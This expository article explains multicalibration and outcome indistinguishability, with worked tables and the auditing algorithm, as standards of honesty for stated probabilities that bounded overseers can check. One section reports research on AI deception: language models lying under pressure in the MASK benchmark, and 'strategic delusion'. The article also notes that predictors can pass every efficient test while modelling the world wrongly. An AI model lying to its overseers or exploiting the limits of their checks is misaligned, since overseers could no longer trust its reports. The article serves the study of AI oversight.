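# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as honesty relative to bounded checkers

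## What does it mean to check a stated probability?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards for judging predictions stated as probabilities. Computer scientists working on algorithmic fairness proposed multicalibration in 2018 and outcome indistinguishability in 2020. Predictions meet either standard when no test in a limited collection can distinguish the stated probabilities from the process that produces the outcomes. Both standards are also relevant to supervising AI systems, because a human supervisor can run only a limited collection of tests.

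Suppose an AI assistant reads several thousand pages of trial data and reports a 70% chance that the regulator will approve a drug. The regulator decides only once, and the person who asked cannot repeat the reading, so the decision is the only further evidence they will get. An approval would be about as consistent with a report of 60% or 90% as with 70%. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) collects real statements of this kind, including Barack Obama's remark that, before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, it was still "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, but that does not settle whether 55% was the right probability.

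### Single cases and sets of cases

A probability stated for one person can be checked against how often the event happened in similar cases, but the result depends on which cases are treated as similar. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with an old puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout, so there are no data on others like him. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

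Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it against the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability each face a version of it. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the year. Each further detail about Sam (age, smoking, diet) shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left. With enough detail, the only probabilities left may be 0 and 1, since someone who knew the position and momentum of every molecule involved in a coin toss could perhaps predict the result with certainty.

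Data can test stated probabilities only on average, over a large set of claims. If the assistant gives 70% to each of 10,000 unrelated claims and only 55% of them prove true, the reports are wrong. Chance can't explain the gap, because the typical sampling error at that size is about half a percentage point. With 100 claims the error is nearer five points, and the outcome of a single claim can't show whether 70% was right.

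Checks on averages can also limit how much two models disagree. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that often disagree by a wide margin. They split the disputed cases into those where model A gives the higher number and those where model B does. At least one of these sets is large, and the two models' average predictions over it are far apart, so the observed average can be close to at most one of them. At least one model is therefore wrong, and the disagreement identifies the cases that prove it. Two models that disagree about a great many people cannot both pass this check, although two models that pass may still disagree about an individual such as Alfred.

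Researchers disagree about how much of the original problem remains. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no real problem, since one can choose a prediction method that is reliable on whichever sets one cares about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the opposite worry, objecting that proponents of a view common in the fairness literature infer the probability of one member from a fact about a group without justifying the inference. That criticism seems right, but it does not apply to someone who gives up on the individual's probability and asks only for guarantees over sets chosen in advance. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) take roughly this approach in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*. They look for simple tests that real probabilities would pass and that can be checked against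 data, and then build predictors that pass them.

### Calibration

A case x is the information the system is given, such as a patient's file or a claim with its supporting documents. The outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A predictor is a function p that gives each case a probability p(x) that its outcome is yes. The true probability p\*(x) is the probability that the real process produces a yes for case x. The true probabilities may all be 0 or 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that nobody sees the values of p\*, only the outcomes.

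A predictor has perfect calibration if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v turn out yes, for every value v that it uses. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a predictor falls short. It takes the gap at each value and averages the gaps, weighted by how often the predictor uses that value:

ECE = Σᵥ Pr[p(x) = v] · | E[y | p(x) = v] − v |

Four assistants judge 100 claims, 70 of which are true. Two of them, the sorter and the exaggerator, split the claims into the same two piles of 50, with 45 true claims in the stronger pile and 25 in the weaker one.

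| Assistant | Reports | ECE | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 70% on every claim | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorter | 90% on the stronger pile, 50% on the weaker | 0 | 0.17 |
| Exaggerator | 100% on the stronger pile, 40% on the weaker | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Oracle | 100% on the true claims, 0% on the false ones | 0 | 0 |

The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it reports the base rate (the overall share of true claims) every time and so doesn't help anyone choose which claims to rely on. The exaggerator is off by ten points in both piles, but most people would still prefer its reports, because they separate the claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

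A calibrated forecast can help people make decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If the person knows the true probabilities, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is merely calibrated, the same rule is still the best of all rules that use only the forecast. Collina and colleagues draw attention to the restriction to rules that use only the forecast. If the forecast never changes, such a rule always gives the same decision, so the guarantee is empty. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person who uses other information, such as what they see out of the window.

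Checking forecasts on smaller sets of days can reveal errors that average out over all days. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always says 50%. These forecasts match the overall frequency of rain, but on odd days, when it always rains, they are 50 percentage points too low. Multicalibration extends this check to many sets at once.

The ECE can also jump when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always no and one whose outcome is always yes. A predictor that assigns exactly 1/2 to both has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, the ECE rises to 0.499, although the new predictions are if anything slightly better. A checker can give each case a weight that depends on the stated probability. One repair is to weaken the checker by allowing only weights that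 change gradually with that probability. The small change in predictions then produces only a tiny error, which is a more sensible result.

### Proper losses

The last column of the table averages (y − p(x))², the squared error, which forecasters also call the Brier score. It belongs to the proper losses, penalties whose expected value is lowest when the report equals the belief. The report is the probability a system states, and its belief is the best estimate it can itself compute. If an assistant's belief is q and its report is r, it expects a penalty of

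q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty. Other natural-looking penalties lack this property. Under the absolute error |y − r|, an assistant whose belief is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1.

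Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of proper scoring to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The two common proper losses are squared error and log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open scores its human forecasters by squared error and Metaculus by log loss. Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), applies squared error to language models' forecasts of real events.

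A proper loss rewards honest reports from any forecaster that wants a low penalty. The listener has a harder time making sense of the score. Gopalan and Hu split the expected squared error of a predictor into two parts:

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p\*(x))²] + E[(y − p\*(x))²]

The p-to-p\* term is the predictor's error, and the y-to-p\* term is randomness that no predictor could remove. We can measure only their sum from the data. The constant assistant's 0.21 could come from a perfect predictor facing claims that each had a 70% chance of coming true, or from an ignorant one facing claims whose truth was already fixed. We can use scores to rank one assistant above another, but we can't tell from a high score whether the world was random or too complicated for the predictor.

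### Sources that a limited observer cannot tell apart

Cryptographers treat data as random if it is too complicated for any efficient program to distinguish from truly random data. More precisely, two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program, given a sample from one or the other, answers "yes" almost equally often in both cases. For example, a generator might stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million-bit string. It can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings, a tiny fraction of all strings that long, and someone with unlimited time could try every key and discover that the string came from the generator. But if the generator is good, no efficient program can reliably tell its output from a million coin tosses. Oded Goldreich's primer *Pseudorandom Generators* concludes that randomness in this sense is "subjective to the observer". *From Entropy to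 Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same idea to machine learning, counting as random whatever an observer with given computing limits cannot predict.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to predictions. In its example, half of all people have a true probability of 1 and the other half have a true probability of 0, so nothing happens by chance. If the two halves are easy to tell apart, a good predictor can come close to p\*. But if no efficient observer can guess a person's half much better than by tossing a coin, then predicting 1/2 for everyone is the best anyone can do with limited computing power. No such observer would notice if real coin tosses replaced the fixed outcomes.

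Many of the claims that people bring to an AI assistant are already either true or false, such as the claim that a program contains a security flaw or that a proof is valid. The true probability of such a claim is 0 or 1, and an answer of "70%" reflects how far somebody's computation got in determining which.

### Truth, honesty and the overseer

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it believes them. An assistant that expects the drug to fail but says it will succeed is truthful but dishonest if the drug succeeds. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because checking it does not require finding out what a machine believes. They also see a loophole in a standard of honesty alone. If training rewards both honesty and stating some convenient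 falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They wrote 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact, and asked language models about the fact both neutrally and under a prompt that gave them a reason to lie. A consistent neutral answer counted as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicted it counted as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they show that models can know more without lying less. The method would misclassify a model that told the same lie in both settings as honest but mistaken. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI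 Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers have no view at all of what a model takes to be true.

A stated probability would be true if it equals p\*(x), and honest if it equals the speaker's belief. When p\*(x) is 0 or 1, any report strictly between 0 and 1 is untrue, though a report of 70% may still be honest. The practical advantage that Evans and colleagues see in truthfulness mostly disappears for stated probabilities, because we can't verify either property from a single outcome.

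This matters most for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made honesty the first target of its research agenda because a deceptive system could hide the information that safety depends on. The agenda describes honesty as relatively easy to be precise about, but lists a formal definition of it as an open problem. Debate, the training method at the centre of the agenda, rewards correct answers, though an honest system can give wrong ones. The team also expects human judges to be systematically mistaken on some questions.

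An overseer in this position is a bounded checker, meaning a person or program that judges predictions and can run only the tests in a given class. Time, skill, computing power and data limit the class. Data is a limit because every check on an average needs many cases with known outcomes. If a system's stated probabilities pass every test the checker could run, has the system been honest with that checker? What kind of training would produce a system whose stated probabilities pass?

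## What do multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability require?

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a given collection. The groups may overlap, and there may be millions of them. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predictor's probabilities. A few lines of algebra show that the two requirements are nearly the same.

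### Fairness to overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect against a kind of discrimination that can arise even from sound data. Their example is a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Suppose the members of some community are on average poor and unlikely to repay. An algorithm built to maximise the lender's returns may distinguish mainly between borrowers elsewhere, where there is more to gain, and give everyone in the community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated within the community, yet the lender turns away the members who would have repaid.

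Accuracy on every possible subset of the community would protect those members, but it would require a predictor that essentially matches p\*, which can't be learned from a small sample of outcomes. To find a standard in between, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, points to a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked them, or they may just have been lucky, since in a large population somebody can always assemble a set of lucky people afterwards. The proposed standard is to hold the algorithm responsible for a set only if a limited program could have picked out its members from the data in advance. Such a program might be a small decision tree, or a rule that combines four attributes, such as "self-employed, under 40, renting, no missed payments". With 100 yes-or-no attributes there are more than 60 million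 four-attribute rules, and none of them has to mention race or sex.

Another of their examples shows why the sets must be recognisable in advance. An algorithm forecasts, a year ahead, the chance of rain on ten winter days in two cities. It gives 80% for each day in city A and 20% for each day in B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains, correctly, that the algorithm predicted a higher chance of rain for A's sunny days than for B's, but nobody could have known a year earlier which days would be sunny. These good forecasts would count as unfair under balance, a fairness criterion that compares average predictions among cases that turned out the same way. Even the true probabilities usually violate balance, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to strengthen calibration instead. Michael Kearns and co-authors, working independently at about the same time,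 extended balance and similar criteria to large collections of groups. They used "auditing" to mean the search for a group on which a predictor fails.

Multicalibration can't correct for missing information or the effects of past discrimination in the data. If the lender's files record only whether people belong to the community, the same low prediction for all its members is the best anyone can do, and it satisfies multicalibration. If past discrimination lowered people's incomes, a predictor that accurately reproduces the effect also satisfies it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that corrective measures may be right in such cases, but treat them as a separate matter.

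### The two group conditions

Let C be a collection of groups. A group S is a set of cases that some program in a limited class can recognise from the information x. A predictor p is multiaccurate on C, with error α, if for every group S in C

| E[p\*(x) | x ∈ S] − E[p(x) | x ∈ S] | ≤ α

The average prediction in the group must be within α of the average true probability. A checker can use the outcomes in place of the true probabilities because both have the same expected average in a group.

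A predictor can be multiaccurate and still be very bad. Suppose every case has a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor assigns 1 to a random half of the cases and 0 to the rest. In any large group chosen without looking at the predictions, the average prediction is about 1/2, which is right, even though every individual prediction is off by 1/2.

Multicalibration excludes this predictor by splitting each group according to the prediction. A predictor is multicalibrated on C, with error α, if for every group S in C and every value v that it uses often enough in S

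| E[p\*(x) | x ∈ S and p(x) = v] − v | ≤ α

The condition includes the words "often enough" because no one can reliably estimate a rate from a few people. In the version that Dwork and colleagues use, if the predictor gives k different values within S, the condition applies only to values given to at least a fraction α/k of the group. The exempt values together cover at most a fraction α of the group. For each remaining value, the error within the slice must be at most α, however small a part of the population the slice is. A looser rule could measure the error relative to the whole population, but a predictor could then satisfy it by scattering cases at random over many values until every slice was too small to matter.

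### Real and simulated outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability starts from a simulation. Draw a case x from the population together with its real outcome y. For comparison, draw a case in the same way but replace its outcome with a simulated one, ỹ, by tossing a coin that lands on yes with probability p(x). Both pairs contain a genuine case, so only the outcomes can give the simulation away. A test A looks at a case, an outcome and perhaps some information about the predictor, and then accepts or rejects. Its advantage is

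| Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)] |

A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test in the class has an advantage of at most ε.

A predictor passes a test if the test accepts simulated files at the same rate as real ones, whether that rate is high or low. Acceptance therefore doesn't mean approval. For example, a test might accept a file if the patient smokes and survived five years. If it accepts 15% of real files and 40% of simulated ones, the predictor fails because the test accepts too many of its simulations.

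### What the checker may see

Dwork and colleagues describe four access levels using the example of a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with five-year outcomes and tries to tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. The tests in the last column are simple illustrations.

| Access level | What the board sees | A test it could run |
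| --- | --- | --- |
| No access | The file and the outcome | Accept if the patient smokes and survived |
| Sample access | Also the program's prediction for that patient | Accept if the patient smokes, the prediction was 70% and the patient survived |
| Oracle access | Also the program's answers about any other patients, real or invented | Accept if the patient survived and the prediction would fall by 20 points for a patient ten years older |
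| Code access | Also the program's full code | Accept if the patient survived and the code never used the blood test |

More access never weakens a board. A board that sees the prediction can ignore it, a board that can query the program can query it on the patient in the file, and a board with the code and enough computing power can run the program.

Oracle access adds something only if the board chooses its questions after reading the file. If it questions the program beforehand and keeps t bits of notes, there are only 2ᵗ possible sets of notes, and each set can be built into its own sample-access test. A predictor that passes all of these tests also passes the board's. But notes taken beforehand can't replace a question that depends on the file, such as what the program would predict for a similar but older patient. Dwork and colleagues apply this to the risk scores that American courts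 use. They argue that auditors who receive only records of past predictions are restricted to weaker tests, so auditors should at least be able to query the program. However, predictors that pass tests with oracle or code access can need far more computing power than predictors that pass sample-access tests.

A real board would look at many files at once, whereas these definitions give each test a single file. Dwork and colleagues show that covering tests that read many files mostly just requires a smaller tolerance. If a test reads m files and has an advantage of ε between m real outcomes and m simulated ones, then replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, changes its acceptance rate by ε over m steps, or ε/m per step on average. A test that picks a step at random and fills in the other files itself therefore has an advantage of ε/m on a single file. So if no comparable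 single-file test has an advantage above 0.05%, no board reading 100 files has an advantage above 5%. The argument needs single-file tests that can draw real samples and query the predictor, or that have the other files built in.

### Every test is a weighted check for bias

Write A(x, 1) = 1 if the test accepts case x with a yes, and A(x, 0) = 1 if it accepts the case with a no. Otherwise these are 0. The real process gives case x a yes with probability p\*(x), so the test accepts real pairs at the rate

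E[p\*(x) A(x, 1) + (1 − p\*(x)) A(x, 0)]

For simulated pairs, the rate is the same expression with p in place of p\*. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives

advantage = | E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) (p\*(x) − p(x))] |

Dwork and colleagues derive this identity in a proof about learning, but it also explains most of what the definitions require. The factor A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) is a weight, equal to 1 for cases the test accepts only with a yes, −1 for cases it accepts only with a no, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The other factor is the predictor's error on the case. So a test adds up errors over some cases, subtracts them over others and ignores the rest. This also holds for tests with oracle or code access to the predictor, which only widens the choice of weights.

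If a test does not see the prediction, it has to choose its weights from x alone. The simplest such test accepts when x is in S and the outcome is yes. Its weight is 1 inside S and 0 outside, so its advantage is

Pr[x ∈ S] · | E[p\*(x) − p(x) | x ∈ S] |

This is the error that multiaccuracy limits, multiplied by the size of the group, so a predictor that passes all such tests is multiaccurate. Conversely, any test without access accepts some set of cases S₁ when the outcome is yes and some set S₀ when the outcome is no. Its weight is the indicator of S₁ minus the indicator of S₀, so its advantage is at most the bias on S₁ plus the bias on S₀. If the predictor is multiaccurate on both sets with error ε/2, the advantage is at most ε.

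A test that sees the prediction can also accept when x is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is yes. Its advantage is

Pr[x ∈ S and p(x) = v] · | E[p\*(x) | x ∈ S and p(x) = v] − v |

Here the second factor is the error that multicalibration limits. The converse works as before, with one pair of sets for each predicted value. This gives the equivalence theorem of Dwork and colleagues, in which no-access indistinguishability corresponds to multiaccuracy and sample-access indistinguishability corresponds to multicalibration, for predictions rounded to a fixed grid. Translating tests into groups, or groups into tests, hardly changes how much computing they need.

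The translation changes the tolerances, sometimes by a great deal. Let γ be the share of the population in the smallest group and m the number of values on the grid. To guarantee multiaccuracy with error α, the theorem requires indistinguishability with ε = αγ. For multicalibration, it requires ε = α²γ/m. With α = 0.1, a smallest group of 5% and ten values, ε is 0.005 for multiaccuracy and 0.00005 for multicalibration. The second is so small because the smallest slice that counts holds only one case in 2,000. To get 100 cases in that slice, enough for a standard error of about five percentage points, a checker needs about 200,000 cases with known outcomes. The tolerance changes less in the other direction, since multicalibration with error ε/4 on the corresponding groups is enough for sample-access indistinguishability with tolerance ε.

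### A predictor that only the finer tests catch

Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities to equal numbers of medical claims (S) and legal claims (T). Within each kind, it assigns 0.4 to half of the claims and 0.6 to the other half. The last two columns give the claims in each row whose outcome is yes, as a percentage of all claims.

| Group | Prediction | Share of claims | True rate | Real yeses | Simulated yeses |
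| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 0.4 | 25% | 0.6 | 15% | 10% |
| S | 0.6 | 25% | 0.4 | 10% | 15% |
| T | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2 | 5% | 10% |
| T | 0.6 | 25% | 0.8 | 20% | 15% |

The assistant is calibrated overall. Among the claims at 0.4, 60% of those in S and 20% of those in T are true, which averages to 40%. The claims at 0.6 likewise average to 60%. The assistant is also multiaccurate on S and T, because the average prediction and the average outcome are 0.5 in each group. The test "in S, outcome yes" accepts 25% of real pairs and 25% of simulated ones, and the test "predicted 0.4, outcome yes" accepts 20% of each.

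The test "in S, predicted 0.4, outcome yes" accepts 15% of real pairs but only 10% of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.05 matches the identity, since the slice holds a quarter of the claims and the predictions there are off by 0.2. On 1,000 claims, the test would accept about 100 if the predictions were right, but it would actually accept about 150. Chance rarely moves such a count by more than 20, so the assistant is not multicalibrated. A doctor who trusted its 0.6 claims over its 0.4 claims in S would be choosing the ones that are true less often.

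A better test detects all four errors at once by accepting a yes in the two rows where the assistant's number is too low and a no in the two rows where it is too high. It accepts 70% of real pairs and 50% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.2. No test that depends only on the group and the prediction can do better, because every row adds its full error to the sum. The algorithms that learn multicalibrated predictors use tests like these to decide what to correct.

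This assumes that the checker can tell S from T. If no test in the class can distinguish the two kinds of claims, the checker can check only the table's overall averages, and the assistant passes.

### Passing without being close to the truth

Dwork and colleagues state plainly that outcome indistinguishability does not require p to be close to p\*. The extreme case is the population described earlier, half certain yeses and half certain noes, with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone. In the identity, p\*(x) − 1/2 is +1/2 for the certain yeses and −1/2 for the certain noes. If w(x) stands for the test's weight, the advantage becomes

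¼ · | E[w(x) | certain yes] − E[w(x) | certain no] |

A test can detect the predictor's error only if the test's average weight differs between the two halves, which means the test can tell them apart to some extent. If no test in the class can, predicting 1/2 for everyone passes. If a simple rule separates the halves, the advantage can be as large as 1/2, and the predictor fails badly. Seeing the prediction doesn't help a test, because it is the same for everyone. Querying the predictor or reading its code doesn't help either, unless the code happens to contain something that helps to sort people.

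How close p must be to p\* therefore depends on the test class. If there were a test for every subset of the population, only predictors close to p\* would pass, but most of those subsets have no short description and no efficient program could recognise them. Dwork and colleagues conclude that, in practice, it is possible to learn an incorrect model of the world whose errors no efficient inspection would reveal.

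Dwork and colleagues consider and reject a stronger requirement, prediction indistinguishability, under which nobody can tell the predictions themselves from the true probabilities. They give a test that takes an outcome y and a probability r and accepts with probability 1 − |y − r|. If all true probabilities are 0 or 1, the test always accepts when it is given the true probabilities. When it is given p(x) instead, it accepts less often, by exactly the average distance between p and p\*. Indistinguishability under this one simple test therefore requires a nearly perfect predictor, which is often impossible. Nobody could run the comparison in practice, also, because it needs p\* as an input.

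Whether a predictor passes also depends on what each file contains. Almost everyone has a different DNA sequence, but it doesn't determine who will repay a loan. If the lender later adds bank records to the files, tests that use the new columns may separate people who looked alike before, and a predictor that used to pass may fail. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the lender can then continue training the old predictor with the larger class of tests.

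### More than two outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, extend the definition to outcomes with many possible values, such as a diagnosis or the length of a hospital stay. For yes-or-no outcomes, one number settles how to run the simulation. With more values the predictor has to supply a whole distribution for each case. The simulation draws from that distribution, and the tests see the case, the outcome and the distribution. The algebra carries over. A test's advantage is the absolute value of

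E[Σᵧ A(x, y) (p\*(y | x) − p(y | x))]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to outcome y in case x. It is still a weighted check for bias, now with a weight for each outcome.

Predicting a full distribution is often too much to ask for, and there are two ways to ask for less. The first is to assume a shape, such as a bell curve, and have the predictor give only its mean and variance. This may be impossible to satisfy, because if real outcomes don't follow a bell curve, some test may detect the mismatch whatever mean and variance the predictor chooses. The second is to have the predictor state a few statistics and leave the rest of the distribution open. For this approach, *Beyond Bernoulli* offers a stricter and a looser standard. The stricter one requires a single full model that has the stated statistics and passes every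 test. The looser one uses only tests whose acceptance rate depends on the outcomes through those statistics. Each test taken alone is then consistent with some full model, but there may be no model that passes them all.

The link to multicalibration also becomes more complicated, because for some statistics the value for a group is not the average of its members' values. Suppose that half of the patients in a group always stay in hospital for 2 days and the other half always stay for 12. Each patient's own variance is zero, but the variance of stays across the group is 25. A checker who compared these two numbers would reject a predictor that was exactly right about every patient. The remedy is to check the variance separately among patients with similar predicted means, as Jung and co-authors did in earlier work on multicalibration for variances and other moments. *Beyond Bernoulli* shows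 that something like this step is necessary.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a more compact definition of multicalibration and multiaccuracy when the number of outcomes is finite. The definition compares two triples for each group. The first consists of group membership, the real outcome and the prediction, and the second replaces the real outcome with a simulated one. A predictor is multicalibrated if the two triples have nearly the same distribution for every group, and multiaccurate if this holds when the prediction is removed from both.

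### A different group for each prediction

The definition of multicalibration fixes a group and then looks at all the predicted values within it. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, let the auditor look at the predicted value and then choose the group. They call the stronger condition swap multicalibration, after a similar idea in the theory of online learning. Let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let v vary over the predicted values as often as the predictor uses them. In the averaged form that they work with, the two conditions are

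multicalibration: max over c of Eᵥ[ | E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] | ] ≤ α

swap multicalibration: Eᵥ[ max over c of | E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] | ] ≤ α

The only change is the position of the maximum, and an example from Dwork, Lin and colleagues shows its effect. The example has 10,000 cases in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. In row k, the cases in the first k columns turn out yes and the others no. The predictor gives k/100 to every case in row k, which is the correct average for the row. The collection has one group per row, made up of the cases in that row that turn out yes. No group holds more than 1% of the population, so a test that uses a single group has an advantage of at most 0.0025, and the predictor is multicalibrated with a very small α. But nearly every predicted value is too low for one of the groups, and a checker who switches to the matching group at each value reaches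 an advantage of about 0.17. Dwork, Lin and colleagues remark that nobody who uses multicalibration as a certificate of fairness would want a predictor like this to qualify.

In practice, the stronger condition, swap multicalibration, is not much harder to achieve. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the known algorithms for multicalibration already achieve it, because they search for a bad group separately at each predicted value. Rounding the predictions of any multicalibrated predictor to a coarse grid also works, but the error is larger. By the bound of Dwork, Lin and colleagues, rounding to ten evenly spaced values turns an error of 0.001 into one of at most 0.06, most of which comes from the rounding itself. Swap multicalibration also fits the existing definition of a test, as long as the class contains tests that use the prediction to select which group to check and whether to look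 for a number that is too high or too low.

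## How is a predictor built that passes every test in a class?

The usual method starts from any predictor and looks for a test that it fails. The failed test shows which predictions are too high or too low, so the method shifts those predictions and repeats the search until the predictor passes every test in the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind to learn multicalibrated predictors, and Dwork and colleagues extended it to tests at every access level.

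### Auditing and updating

A test A gives case x the weight w(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), and s is the average of w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x)) over all cases. The test's advantage is the absolute value of s, and the sign of s gives the direction of the error. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Set p(x) = 1/2 for every case, or take an existing predictor.
2. Audit the predictor. For each test, estimate s by averaging w(x)(y − p(x)) over cases with known outcomes. If no test has an advantage above ε, stop and return p.
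3. Otherwise, pick a test that fails and replace p(x) with p(x) + s·w(x) for every case.
4. Clip the predictions, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Go back to step 2.

The test for smokers who survived five years accepted 15% of real files and 40% of simulated ones, so s = −0.25. Only smokers have a non-zero weight, so the algorithm lowers every smoker's prediction by 25 percentage points. If half of the patients smoke, smokers' predictions were 50 percentage points too high on average. The update removes half of that error and leaves the rest for later rounds.

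Building a predictor to pass tests that see the prediction or query the predictor seems circular, because those tests need the finished predictor as an input. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by running the tests on the current predictor in each round. A correction can still make the predictor fail a test it passed before, so the proof that the algorithm stops needs a measure of progress other than the number of failed tests, which may go up.

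### Why it stops

The measure is the mean squared distance to the true probabilities, D(p) = E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²]. Nobody can compute it, but only the proof needs it. An update changes D by

D(p) − D(p + s·w) = 2s · E[w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x))] − s² · E[w(x)²] ≥ 2s² − s² = s²

The first expectation is s by definition, and the second is at most 1. A failed test has |s| > ε, so every update lowers D by more than ε². Clipping can only lower it further, because p\*(x) lies between 0 and 1. If the algorithm starts from 1/2 everywhere, no prediction is off by more than 1/2, and D is at most 1/4. Since D can't fall below zero, there are at most 1/(4ε²) updates. For ε = 0.05 that is 100 updates, whether the class holds ten tests or ten billion, and however complicated p\* may be. (Dwork and colleagues shift by s/2 instead of s, which guarantees three quarters of the progress per round.)

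A larger shift is better when the test concerns few cases. If the weight is non-zero on a share π of the population, the best shift is s/π, which lowers D by s²/π. For a single cell, meaning the members of one group who receive one predicted value, this shift replaces the prediction with the cell's average outcome. If the prediction was off by g, D falls by πg². With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups of at least 5% of the population, each multiaccuracy correction lowers D by at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 500 corrections. Multicalibration has to correct cells as small as 1/2,000 of the population, so by the same calculation there can be up to 50,000.

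The idea is older than multicalibration. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a kind of regularity lemma. They showed that for any function with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, a limited number of tests can be combined into a simple function that no test in the class can distinguish from the original. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit them with the multiaccuracy version of the algorithm.

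Trevisan and his co-authors also gave a proof using game theory. One player picks a test (with either sign), the other picks a predictor, and the first player's payoff is s. If the first player commits to a random mixture of tests, the second can predict 1 wherever the mixture's average weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The average payoff is then at most zero, because true probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the second player can do this against every mixture of tests, the minimax theorem implies that some fixed mixture of these 0-or-1 predictors keeps the average payoff at or below zero against every test. Averaging the predictors in that mixture gives a single predictor that passes. This argument covers tests that don't depend on the prediction. Unlike the updating algorithm, it shows that a passing predictor exists without finding one.

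### Repairing the two-group example

The assistant with equal numbers of medical claims (S) and legal claims (T) gave a probability of 0.4 to half of each kind and 0.6 to the other half. In S, the claims given 0.4 were true at a rate of 0.6, and those given 0.6 were true at a rate of 0.4. In T, the corresponding rates were 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows what happens if the algorithm corrects one failing cell at a time by changing its prediction to the cell's average outcome.

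| Round | Failing cell | New prediction | D afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | 0.040 |
| 1 | S at 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 2 | S at 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 3 | T at 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| 4 | T at 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.005 |

Round 1 corrects the predictions it changes, but it gives those claims the same prediction as the rest of S. In round 2 the cell "S at 0.6" therefore contains all the medical claims, which are true 50% of the time on average. The final predictor assigns 0.5 to every claim in S, although half of them are true 60% of the time and the other half 40%. It passes every test that uses only the group and the prediction, because no such test can separate the two halves any more. The assistant's original predictions did separate them, though they were lower for the half that is true more often, and the repair lost that information.

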